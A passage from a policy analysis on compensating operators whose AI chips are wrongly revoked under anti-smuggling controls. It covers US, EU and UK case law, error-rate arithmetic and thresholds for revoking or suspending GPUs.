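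Ordinary business-interruption insurance often wouldn't cover the loss, because it usually requires physical damage, and many policies exclude government seizures or orders. An insurer could write a special policy that paid a fixed amount per GPU per day. If the chance of a wrongful 30-day revocation were one in 200 each year, the expected cost for this fleet would be about $7,400 a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. But that probability is invented, and no actual error rate has been published. Insurers would also worry about a single mistake affecting hundreds of policyholders. Paying only after a successful appeal would stop smugglers from collecting, but a company short of cash might need a loan to survive until then.

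The other possibility is to make whoever asked for the revocation pay if the accusation was wrong, as Philips proposed for its copy-protection scheme. This works best when the accuser is a company with money and its own reasons to accuse, such as a competitor or a distributor in a dispute with the operator. An individual informant couldn't afford to cover the loss. An indemnity from the Commerce Department would be the most useful, since Commerce is likely to ask for many of the revocations. But American agencies generally can't promise open-ended indemnities without permission from Congress.

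## Can a government be made to pay for a wrongful revocation?

Under current law, a government would probably owe an honest operator little or nothing. American courts have repeatedly rejected claims from innocent owners who lost money because of law enforcement or sanctions, and since 2022 British sanctions law has allowed damages only for bad faith. EU courts do compensate some wrongly sanctioned companies, but a typical award would only pay to rent 1,024 GPUs for about a day.

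### Property taken for public use

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The owner doesn't have to show that any official was careless, so a "takings" claim seems well suited to a revocation made by honest mistake, but courts read "public use" narrowly.

In August 2000 AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, delivered about $150,000 of Viagra and other pills to a pharmacy that never finished paying for them. AmeriSource therefore still owned the pills when prosecutors seized the pharmacy's stock as evidence. It asked prosecutors to keep a sample and return the rest before it expired. They replied that they needed to show the jury all the pills and would return them in time. But they never used the pills as evidence, and kept them until they were worthless.

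The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most money claims against the US government, held in *AmeriSource Corporation v. United States* (2008) that the government owed AmeriSource nothing, even though the company was innocent. It reasoned that seizing evidence is an exercise of the "police power", the government's general authority to enforce the law, and not a taking for public use. The judges called the outcome unfair and suggested that Congress might provide compensation in future.

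Their opinion also describes an earlier case in which customs officers seized three shipments of processor cooling fans over fake trademark stickers, took no forfeiture action for four years, and returned the fans when they were worth only scrap. The importer got no compensation either. GPUs also lose value as newer models appear, so a long dispute could do similar damage.

A revoked GPU stays in its owner's building, which makes revocation more like a sanctions freeze than a seizure. The leading case on freezes concerns Chris Paradissiotis, a Cypriot who worked for an American oil company and held options to buy 2,250 of its shares. In 1991 the US Treasury listed him as an agent of Libya because he was a director of a Libyan government-controlled company. He asked for permission to sell or exercise the options before they expired. The Treasury refused, and the options expired in March 1997.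 He argued that the Treasury could have kept the proceeds frozen instead.

In *Chris Paradissiotis, Plaintiff-appellant, v. United States, Defendant-appellee* (2002), the Federal Circuit rejected Paradissiotis's claim for two reasons. Sanctions are meant to cause losses, and they would hardly work if their targets could "stand in line to be compensated". He had also taken the risk knowingly, since the Libyan sanctions had been in force for four years when he took the step that exposed him to them.

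An honest operator could distinguish itself from Paradissiotis on both points. Another court had already upheld his listing, whereas nobody intends an anti-smuggling rule to hurt a company that hasn't smuggled. The operator also did nothing to cause the revocation, except perhaps by buying the chips. If it bought them after the rules took effect, that could matter, because it would have had notice that a revocation was possible. The court also stated a broad principle that valid national security measures can destroy the value of people's contracts without amounting to a taking.

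Courts usually judge a rule that restricts property without seizing it by its economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A claim over a short revocation would be weak on economic impact. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and a month without GPUs looks minor by comparison. A permanent revocation that the authority refused to undo, even after an inspector had cleared the company, would support a much stronger claim.

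A takings claim also assumes that the government had the authority to do what it did. If the operator's complaint is that Commerce broke its own rules, the operator has a different claim, which would normally lead to reinstatement rather than compensation.

The police-power rule is less settled than *AmeriSource* suggests. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch noted that the Court had never decided whether a police-power exception exists. An operator might therefore find some sympathy at the Supreme Court, but it would first have to lose in the lower courts, which would take several years.

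The operator would also need to show that the government was responsible. If Nvidia revoked the GPUs on its own initiative, there is no government action to challenge. If Commerce pressured Nvidia without issuing an order, the operator could cite a 2014 case about car dealers who lost their franchises when the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler. In that case, the Federal Circuit accepted that the government can be responsible for another company's decision if it coerced the company, but not if it only persuaded it.

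A foreign operator would find it even harder to win compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* says the Constitution only partly protects a friendly foreigner's property, depending on whether the owner has "substantial connections" with the United States. Owning American chips probably isn't enough. The claims court also hears foreigners only if their own country lets Americans sue its government, though that condition should be easier to meet. American owners can lose too. The Congressional Research Service cites failed takings claims by two charities, the Holy Land Foundation and the Global Relief Foundation, whose assets the Treasury had blocked.

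### Negligence by officials

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, probably including a clerk's reversal of two digits in a serial number, much as they could sue a private employer. But the Act excludes claims "arising in a foreign country", and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court held that this covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake happened in the United States. A Malaysian company that lost rent in Malaysia because of a clerk's mistake in Washington would therefore have no claim under the Act. Since the chip rules are about exported chips, this exclusion would bar claims by nearly every operator they affect.

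An operator that suffered its loss inside the United States would face other exclusions. The government isn't liable for decisions that involve judgement about public policy, even bad ones. Choosing how much weight to give a slow ping, or whether to inspect before revoking, would probably qualify. The protection doesn't apply when officials skip a mandatory step, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a claim proceed from the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that the regulations required.

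The wording of the chip rules could therefore matter a lot. Skipping an inspection before ordering a revocation would be a protected choice if the rules provided that Commerce "may" inspect the fleet, but it might be negligence if they provided that Commerce "must". The operator would still have to find a state law that makes private companies pay for purely financial losses of this kind, and many states are reluctant to impose that liability. The Act also bars claims for interference with contract rights, a description that closely fits what happens when customers refuse a company's GPUs.

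Another exclusion covers goods detained by customs or other law enforcement officers. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to an art collector who had been acquitted of smuggling and said that Customs had damaged his collection while holding it. This exclusion might not cover revocation, because nobody has detained the GPUs. It would be an obstacle if inspectors took GPUs away for testing and broke them.

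### Owners who defeat a forfeiture

Congress has been more generous to people whose property the government tries to confiscate. Under the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, the government must pay the reasonable legal fees of an owner who "substantially prevails" in a civil forfeiture case, even if the government acted reasonably. The Act also relaxed the detained-goods exclusion for property that officers seized for forfeiture and then damaged or lost, provided that the property was not forfeited and the owner had no related conviction.

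The Act wouldn't compensate a company for lost rent. The government owes pre-judgment interest only on things like cash or the proceeds of an early sale, not on a machine that sat idle. A company could recover its legal fees if the government tried to confiscate its GPUs, but not if the government only revoked their certificates, because revocation doesn't start a forfeiture case. This is true even if the company would lose the same amount of business either way.

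Owners can also lose a claim over forfeited property by suing in the wrong court. In *Innovair Aviation Limited v. US*, a company persuaded the claims court that the government had taken its property without compensation during a drug forfeiture. The Federal Circuit reversed because the claims court had no jurisdiction.

Outside forfeiture, another statute requires the government to pay a winning party's legal fees if the government's position wasn't "substantially justified". Companies with a net worth above $7 million or more than 500 employees generally can't use it. A company with $37 million of GPUs would exceed the net worth limit unless it had borrowed most of the money to buy them.

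### Fifty thousand euros

EU law gives wrongly sanctioned companies a better chance of compensation, though the amounts awarded so far have been disappointingly small. The claimant must prove a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, actual damage, and a causal link between them. When an institution has discretion, a breach is sufficiently serious if the institution gravely and manifestly disregarded the limits on that discretion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2017* (2018), so an ordinary mistake isn't enough.

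Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company, was the first sanctions claimant to win damages. In 2011 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, froze its assets and described it as a communications firm that had supplied equipment for a secret nuclear site. The company denied being a communications firm or supplying the site. The Council's only evidence was another government's proposal to list it. The EU's General Court annulled the listing and awarded damages in 2014, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld both the liability and the amount in 2017.

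Safa Nicu asked for €7.66 million and received €50,000, less than 1%, for the damage to its reputation. European Sanctions' *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (2014) notes that the judges didn't explain the figure, except to say that it seemed fair. The company got nothing for its closed bank accounts, lost suppliers and four contracts it couldn't perform, because it hadn't proved those losses well enough.

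Another Iranian company, Fulmen, failed in the same way when it claimed about €11 million for financial losses from a listing that lasted nearly three and a half years. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber) of 2 July 2019* (2019) rejected that entire claim but again awarded €50,000. Fulmen produced a letter from a French bank closing its subsidiary's account, but the letter didn't give the sanctions as the reason. Fulmen also claimed for a €2.8 million advance to an Austrian supplier, but it referred the judges to a bundle of annexes without saying which page proved the debt, and they declined to search for it.

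A cloud company might do better, because it bills by the hour and its customers' software records why it refused a GPU. A log showing that a hospital's verifier rejected 200 GPUs as "revoked" at 09:14, followed by the hospital's cancellation at 10:00, would be much stronger evidence than Fulmen's letter. The company should ask departing customers to put their reasons in writing while they still remember them.

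A claim would still need a sufficiently serious breach. Revoking a fleet with no evidence and ignoring the owner's objections for months might be one. Relying for a week on a plausible location reading that proved wrong probably wouldn't. The General Court particularly criticised the Council for leaving Fulmen on the list for another 21 months after losing in court, without rechecking its case. An authority that kept GPUs revoked while it appealed against a ruling in the operator's favour could face the same criticism.

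Even an unlawful sanctions listing doesn't guarantee compensation. According to Tehran Bureau's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union*, Fereydoun Mahmoudian, who had challenged the sanctions alongside Fulmen, received €71,000, and the award survived an appeal in 2021. But Counsel's *Jannatian v European Council* describes a claimant who got nothing because the judges considered it sufficient redress to declare his listing unlawful. Beaver's *Oligarch's Son Loses Claim For €7M Sanctions Compensation* (2025) reports that the son of a Russian oil and gas tycoon lost a claim for more than €7.5 million over unlawful sanctions in December 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *War in Ukraine* (2026), Roman Abramovich's claim for non-financial harm failed in September 2026 because the court upheld his sanctions, so there was no unlawful act to compensate.

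None of this would help a European company whose chips the American government had revoked. Fulmen sought compensation from the EU for harm caused by American sanctions, but the EU General Court refused because the American measures didn't depend on the European ones.

### Bank Mellat

The largest sanctions claim against the British government ended without a judgment on damages. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the British financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013. A majority found that the Treasury had arbitrarily singled out one bank for a risk that other banks dealing with Iran also posed. The court also found that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before the order took effect.

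British courts don't normally award damages just because an official decision was unlawful. The bank therefore relied on the Human Rights Act, which also protects possessions and lets courts award damages where necessary. It eventually sought about $1.6 billion. The Treasury settled in June 2019 on confidential terms, so the case shows that a wrongly restricted company can force a government to negotiate, but not what a court would have awarded.

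In March 2022, within three weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Parliament restricted damages for people who challenge decisions under the main British sanctions statute. Courts can now award damages only if officials acted in bad faith, not if they were merely careless. An operator harmed by an honest mistake would therefore get no damages, and bad faith might be hard to prove even against a reckless official.

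The 2022 limit applies to sanctions decisions. If a British authority revoked chips under ordinary export-control powers, the operator could perhaps still bring a human rights claim like Bank Mellat's. The government could presumably block such claims too, and a few large ones would give it a reason to.

### Paying without fault

The outcome of these cases mostly depends on how badly officials behaved. That test suits chip revocation poorly, because a careful official could still revoke the wrong GPUs if a cable fault and an outdated register supported the same wrong conclusion. If compensation requires fault, the operator bears the whole loss, although everyone else benefits from enforcement against smuggling. The judges in *AmeriSource* thought that sharing such losses was sensible policy.

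Supporters also argue that compensation would make the authority more careful. An authority that pays nothing for mistakes has little financial reason to spend $5,000 on sending an inspector before a revocation that costs a company $49,000 a day. But this depends on who pays. A central Treasury fund usually pays successful claims against American agencies, so the officials who made the mistake may hardly notice. Charging the payments to the authority's own budget would give it a stronger incentive, but could also leave it with less money for inspections and so lead to more mistakes.

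The opposite worry is that the authority, like a maker facing large bills, would hesitate to revoke chips that really had been smuggled. The UK Supreme Court held in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013) that a public regulator that asks a court to freeze somebody's assets while enforcing the law doesn't generally have to promise to cover the losses if the regulator turns out to be wrong, partly because the fear of paying could discourage it from doing its job. Private litigants who ask for a freeze usually do have to make that promise.

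Some claims would also be fraudulent. If the rental market collapsed and half of a company's GPUs sat idle, a payment of $48 a day for each revoked GPU would be better than no rent. The company might delay its ping replies on purpose to get the GPUs revoked, then blame a faulty cable. An authority could reduce the temptation by paying less than the market rent, and only for GPUs that had customers in the weeks before the revocation.

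The public cost is hard to estimate without a published error rate. If authorities wrongly revoked 10,000 GPUs a year for ten days each, compensation of $48 per GPU per day would cost $4.8 million a year. That is not much for a national programme, but the 10,000 figure is a guess. Political opposition may be a bigger problem, because most of the money would go to foreign companies, and some voters would hear that the government was paying people it had accused of smuggling.

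### Who would pay, and when

A statutory fund would be the most straightforward way to pay without proof of fault. The United States already compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. If makers exported a million AI chips a year, a similar levy of $5 a chip would cover the $4.8 million in the example above and add about 0.01% to the price of a $35,880 GPU. But the earlier example, in which one badly registered landmark led to the revocation of 100,000 GPUs for a month, would cost $144 million, or about 29 years of contributions. The fund would therefore need a limit per incident or a guarantee from the Treasury.

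The government could also make the fixed daily payments suggested earlier as a contract term. Such payments would have suited Safa Nicu and Fulmen, which lost most of their claims because they couldn't prove their financial losses. American law already uses a fixed scale for people wrongly convicted of federal crimes, who can receive up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or about $137 a day. At the full rent of $48 a day per GPU, the owner of three idle GPUs would receive more than that. A member of Congress might reasonably object, so the rate for chips may have to be well below the full rent.

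The start date for compensation could matter as much as the rate. The authority could pay from the first day, which would compensate for every mistake, or only from the day it had enough evidence to correct the mistake. In the earlier case of the unrecorded move, paying from day 2, when the evidence cleared most of the fleet, would cover about $246,000 of the company's $344,000 loss. Paying from that day would also give the authority a reason to correct mistakes quickly without making it afraid to act on a suspicious reading.

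Paying the legal fees of successful appellants would be cheaper and easier to defend, since Congress already provides for this in forfeiture cases. It would most help companies that have a good case but can't afford to bring it. It wouldn't help a company that won quickly without a lawyer, and it might encourage lawyers to spend two months disputing an error that could be corrected in two days. Capping fees for simple record errors should prevent most of these delays.

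The remaining option is to require anyone who requests an urgent revocation to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that a court can use to pay the operator if the request proves wrong. American courts normally require one from anyone seeking a preliminary injunction. Trademark law goes further when a company gets a court to seize supposedly counterfeit goods without warning their owner. The company must provide security, and if the seizure was wrongful, the owner can recover lost profits, compensation for damage to its reputation and usually its legal fees. This is much better for the owner than the $25 per device in the HDCP licence.

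A bond covering 30 days' rent for 1,024 GPUs would be about $1.5 million. Individual informants couldn't afford that, so the rule should apply only to companies that request the revocation, not to people who merely report what they saw.

The US government doesn't have to post a bond when it seeks an injunction in federal court. A bond rule with the same exemption would not cover Commerce, which would probably request many of the urgent revocations. A statute could protect operators better by requiring Commerce to set aside part of its enforcement budget for each urgent request and to return the money to that budget if the revocation turned out to be right.

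## How should wrongful revocation be weighed against restoring diverted chips?

Most of the protections proposed so far would sometimes protect smugglers too, so an authority that restores chips readily will re-enable some diverted ones. But rarely restoring chips could put honest companies out of business. The right balance depends partly on how common diversion is, because when smuggling is rare enough, most of the people flagged by even an accurate check will be innocent.

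### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose an authority checks 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 2% of them. The check catches 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These percentages are invented, since nobody appears to have published measured ones. The authority would flag 1,900 diverted chips and 980 honest ones, so about a third of its accusations would be wrong. The same check does much better or worse if the share of diverted chips changes:

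| Chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 190 | 998 | 84% |

Repeating the check increases false alarms. If the authority ran it every month and each month's errors were independent, about 11% of honest chips would fail at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

The errors wouldn't be independent, because GPUs in the same building share a network connection, a firewall and an entry in the register. Suppose the 98,000 legitimate chips sit in 98 data centres of 1,000 each, every data centre belongs to a different company, and every error affects a whole site. The authority would still wrongly flag 980 chips a month on average. But in about 37% of months it would flag none, and in most of the others it would flag every chip owned by one or two companies. A company that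 lost all 1,000 of its GPUs might close, even though 98 companies would barely notice losing ten each.

Errors can also persist. A data centre whose connection always takes an indirect route would fail every month, and the authority might count a dozen failures with the same cause as separate pieces of evidence. An honest chip would fail three checks about once in a million tries if the errors were independent, but about once in a hundred if the same bad route caused all three.

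Adding a different kind of check helps far more than repeating the same one. If inspectors examined the 2,880 flagged chips in the 2% example, and made errors at the same rates as the first check but for unrelated reasons, they would confirm about 1,805 diverted chips and wrongly confirm about 10 that were not diverted. Only about 0.5% of the confirmed cases would then be wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering checks in roughly this way.

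Smugglers will also adapt. Baker and colleagues (2025) reason in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational violator will evade whichever check is least likely to catch it. If smugglers learned to evade the pings and the authority caught only 30% of diverted chips, 62% of the flags in the 2% example would be wrong, even though the authority would be wrongly flagging no more chips than before.

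### How much diversion there is

The best estimates suggest the 2% in the example is about right for the world as a whole, but they are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

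Epoch AI started from public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and from reports about sellers in China. The largest source of uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter has been detected, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also assumes that the allegations are only about 80% accurate, which is one of the few published guesses at how often an accusation of chip smuggling is wrong or exaggerated.

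Other evidence is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish the amount. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, though a gap this wide is suspicious. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and said its counts almost certainly understate the total.

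The worldwide rate of diversion is a poor guide to whether a particular operator has diverted chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which have a known owner. Many belong to large American companies that have no obvious reason to smuggle them. Diversion is presumably much rarer among those chips, and more common among chips sold to new, little-known cloud companies in Southeast Asia. An authority could reasonably treat a slow ping from the second group as stronger evidence. But it would then accuse more companies in that region, find more smuggling there because it looked harder, and take that as grounds for more suspicion. Random checks elsewhere would help correct this.

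Estimates of how many chips were diverted can differ widely even for one company. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Commerce put on the Entity List in November, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them in a late-2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it didn't say how many were in those warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. On this evidence, the company could have diverted 37% of its chips or almost none.

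### When to revoke

An authority that can't be certain has to compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that somebody has diverted a chip, W the cost of revoking it if it is honest, and D the harm of leaving it in use if it is diverted. Revoking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × D. Revoking is therefore better when

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W/(W + D).

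The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. As Koppl (2018) restates it, a court should convict only if the expected harms of acquittal exceed its expected benefits. In the notation used here, the version in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is p > 1/(1 + D/W), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W.

If D is four times W, the threshold for revocation is 20%. A single flag in the 2% example means a 66% chance of diversion, so the authority should revoke. In the 0.2% example the chance is 16%, so it should leave the chip active and investigate.

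If W is four times D, the threshold is 80%, and one flag isn't enough to justify revocation in either example. If an inspection whose errors are unrelated to the flag's errors confirms the flag, the probability of diversion is above 99% in the first example and about 95% in the second, so the authority should revoke in both.

Günther (2026) notes in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that several scholars have criticised Kaplan for counting only the harm of mistakes, when correct decisions may also differ in value. The formula can account for this if W and D each measure the difference between a correct decision and a mistaken one. D is then the harm that revocation would actually prevent, which may be much less than the total harm a diverted chip does, since a secret laboratory can keep using a revoked GPU. An authority should therefore need stronger evidence when revocation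 would prevent less harm. For example, if the chip's total harm is four times W but revocation would prevent only a tenth of it, the threshold rises from 20% to 71%.

W can also be close to zero. A GPU in a warehouse earns no rent, so suspending it costs an honest owner almost nothing if the authority lifts the suspension before the GPU is due to be installed. Suspension would have been a sensible way to treat any of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips that really were in storage. Suspending 50,000 rented GPUs would have cost $2.4 million a day, at the $48 per GPU assumed earlier.

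### Reversibility, delay and fleet size

A longer revocation harms an honest operator more, but it also prevents more use of a diverted chip. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) points out that multiplying both sides of a comparison by the same number doesn't change which is larger. So a month's revocation doesn't need better evidence than a week's merely because it lasts longer. The evidence threshold changes when something increases or reduces one side proportionally more than the other.

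Reversibility mostly affects W. If the authority puts an honest GPU's certificate on hold and releases it after a week, the operator loses $336. If it revokes the certificate permanently and the operator has to buy a new GPU, the loss is over $35,000. In the first week, a hold stops a diverted chip just as well as permanent revocation does, so the authority should need less evidence to impose a hold.

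Delay changes both costs, usually in opposite directions. In the first few days, leaving a diverted chip alone may give a smuggler time to move it or sell it to an unsuspecting buyer, but that danger is mostly past after three months. An honest company loses only rent in the first week, but by the third month it may have lost customers for good or defaulted on its loans. Suppose D is $1,344 per chip and W is $336 in the first week, and the figures have swapped by the twelfth. The threshold would rise from 20% to 80%. An authority that was 50% sure throughout that the chips were diverted should hold them in the first week and release them by the twelfth.

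Fleet size can favor either restoring the chips or keeping them revoked. Revoking 1,000 GPUs may close a company that could have survived losing 50, so W per chip rises with the share of the fleet affected. But 1,000 diverted GPUs in one building can train a larger model than the same number scattered among small laboratories, so D per chip may rise too.

The rule is more useful in the earlier example where 50 of a company's 1,000 GPUs went to China. If the authority doesn't know which 50, each GPU has a 5% chance of being one of them. Revoking the whole fleet makes sense only if D is more than 19 times W, unless the authority has reason to think the company will divert more. Spending a day identifying the missing GPUs would be better for almost everyone than revoking the whole fleet.

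### Restoring a chip need not be harder than revoking it

An authority should use the same threshold for revoking a chip and restoring it. If it revokes a chip when the probability of diversion is above 20%, it should restore the chip when new evidence brings the probability below 20%. If it instead waits until the probability falls below 2%, a chip at 10% will stay revoked on evidence that would not have justified revoking it. The Entity List has this kind of asymmetry, since the committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

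Some asymmetries are defensible. A small gap between the two thresholds is reasonable, because an authority shouldn't switch certificates on and off every time the probability moves between 19% and 21%. The operator can also usually produce evidence more easily than the authority can. If the authority asks for a simple test and gets no answer for a month, the probability of diversion, p, rises, but the threshold stays the same.

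Repeated appeals are a better reason for caution. If a smuggler appeals every month and has a 5% chance of fooling the reviewer each time, the chance of at least one success in a year is 46%. Requiring new evidence for each further appeal would deal with this without making the first appeal harder.

### Putting a price on the harm

The most obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows D. The price of smuggled chips gives a very rough starting point. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For a $35,880 GPU that lasts four years, that is $259 to $345 a week, close to the $336 a week an honest operator would lose. If the harm equalled what the buyer paid, the threshold would be around 50%.

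But the price a laboratory pays for a chip doesn't measure the harm the chip does to others. That harm could be greater than the price, since smuggled chips may make up a third of China's computing power and could help its military or its leading AI companies. It could also be smaller, because Chinese companies may have legal alternatives. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs have legally entered mainland China since December 2025, and wrote in early November 2026 that Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad legally. If a laboratory can replace a revoked chip with a rented one, revocation prevents less harm. Commerce's November rules on remote access may make renting harder, which would raise D.

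*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand into illicit supply chains, where nobody can monitor it. The paper is mainly about restrictions on AI models, and its evidence on chips shows that smuggling followed export controls but doesn't establish that the smuggling outweighed the controls' benefits. Still, an honest company whose chips are wrongly revoked might buy replacements from a less scrupulous supplier.

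An authority can use the rule without agreeing on a value for D. Officials who revoke at a 10% probability of diversion are implicitly treating D as nine times W. A week's revocation of 1,000 GPUs costs an honest company $336,000, so the officials would have to believe that a week's use of 1,000 diverted GPUs does about $3 million of harm. They may have good reasons to believe this, and Congress or a reviewer could ask for those reasons.

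A more serious objection applies to any use of probabilities. If smugglers had diverted a quarter of the chips in some region and the threshold were 20%, the authority could apparently revoke every chip there without checking any of them, which few people would accept. Allen and Stein reject numerical standards of proof and argue that courts should ask which side's account makes the most sense, given how coherent it is and how much of the evidence it covers. In a chip dispute, the reviewer would ask whether diversion or a cable fault better explained the slow replies, the network provider's log and the serial numbers in the racks.

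That approach is probably better for a final hearing, where both sides have produced their evidence. It is less helpful at the start, when the authority has one reading and must decide whether to leave the chips running. A sensible compromise would require some evidence about the particular chips before any revocation, however bad the regional average looks, and use the cost rule to decide how much evidence is enough for a temporary hold.

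Günther objects to thresholds below one half because a judge would then convict people who were probably innocent. Günther's threshold is always above one half and rises with the severity of the punishment, reaching about 91% in an example with a 30-year murder sentence. But Günther deliberately leaves out the benefits of preventing future crimes, and prevention is the main purpose of putting a chip on hold. Kaplow compares such decisions to medicine, where a doctor will give a mild treatment for a deadly disease even if the patient probably doesn't have it. A week's hold on a GPU can be similarly mild, but a permanent revocation looks more like punishment and would be hard to defend at a 20% threshold.

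### Smugglers and buyers respond to the standard

The rule so far treats the number of smugglers as fixed, but that number will partly depend on how much proof the authority needs. Kaplow describes a basic trade-off between deterring harmful acts and "chilling" desirable ones, meaning people give up legitimate activities for fear of a mistaken penalty.

Revocation could deter smuggling by lowering the price of smuggled chips. Suppose a buyer in China would pay $71,760 for a GPU that costs $35,880 elsewhere. A buyer who saw a one-in-four chance of the GPU becoming worthless might pay a quarter less, which would halve the smuggler's margin. The effect would be much weaker for buyers who never need a valid certificate.

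The average cost of mistakes to honest buyers looks small by comparison. An 11% yearly chance of losing a GPU for 30 days would cost about $160 a year, less than 1% of the $17,520 the GPU could earn. That might put off a few buyers, but many more, along with their banks, might worry about losing a whole fleet at once. Limiting the worst case, for example by capping how much of a fleet the authority could suspend without an inspection, would therefore reassure buyers more than slightly lowering the error rate.

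Suspicion can discourage buyers even if nobody revokes a chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had remote shutdown switches. The think tank CNAS (2025), however, recommended location checks that would let an owner prove a chip isn't in China. A buyer who expects to be accused anyway might welcome such checks, particularly if passing them led to faster clearance.

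Kaplow argues that a stricter standard of proof can, in plausible settings, increase the number of false convictions. For chips, this might happen if a stricter standard halved the error rate in each investigation but encouraged so much smuggling that the authority investigated three times as many honest companies. The number of wrongful revocations would then rise by half. There is no evidence that smugglers are this sensitive to the standard of proof, but the possibility is a reason to measure the effects of rule changes.

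The best standard of proof may also depend on how the authority finds its suspects. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) finds important differences between monitoring by officials looking for violations, investigations that begin with a particular harmful act, and random audits. A case might begin with a smuggled GPU found in Shenzhen or with a failed random ping, and a single percentage threshold for both would probably be wrong.

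### Smugglers can appeal too

Some guilty companies will appeal, though smugglers have good reason to avoid a procedure that starts with an inspection. Suppose the operators of 90% of the wrongly flagged chips in the 2% example agree to an inspection, but the operators of only 10% of the diverted chips do. That leaves 882 wrongly flagged chips and 190 diverted ones, so the diverted share falls from 66% to 18%, below the 20% threshold, before any inspection takes place.

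The Super Micro case is a warning against relying on an operator's agreement to an inspection as evidence of innocence. According to Fortune (2026), the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants staged thousands of replica servers and reused them to fool a Commerce Department audit. If the operators of half the diverted chips also agreed to inspections, 52% of the chips up for inspection would be diverted, and agreement would be much weaker evidence of innocence.

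The inspection therefore has to be hard to fake. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act because its audits are only "periodic", and a company that knows the date can prepare. A short-notice visit in which each GPU signs a fresh random number would expose non-working replicas. Even then, an inspector may learn only about sites the company has listed. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on facility visits, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s.

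The authority also shouldn't assume that companies that don't appeal are guilty. A small operator may not be able to afford a lawyer, or may have a confidential customer who won't let an inspector into the room. The revocation letter may also have gone to the reseller instead of the operator.

### Four ways to handle the wait

Someone has to bear the risk between the first flag and the final decision. The authority could revoke the chips before a hearing, or leave them active until the hearing is over. It could also suspend them for a fixed period and restore them if it hasn't proved its case by the deadline, or return them early to operators who accept monitoring.

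The table compares these policies for the flagged chips in the 2% and 0.2% examples. It assumes that a full hearing takes 90 days and reaches the right answer. It also assumes that each day without a GPU costs an honest operator $48 in rent, and that each day a diverted GPU is in use does $48 of harm. The suspension lasts seven days, and the authority misses the deadline for a quarter of the chips. Under monitoring, the operators of 90% of the legitimately held chips and 10% of the diverted ones accept inspections and get their chips back after two days. Inspectors catch the returned diverted chips 30 days later. The other chips stay suspended until the hearing ends.

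| Policy | Honest operators' loss (2% diverted) | Days of diverted use (2% diverted) | Total cost (2% diverted) | Total cost (0.2% diverted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke first, hear later | $4.2 million | 0 | $4.2 million | $4.3 million |
| Hear first | 0 | 171,000 | $8.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Suspend with a deadline | $0.3 million | 39,425 | $2.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Restore under monitoring | $0.5 million | 5,700 | $0.8 million | $0.5 million |

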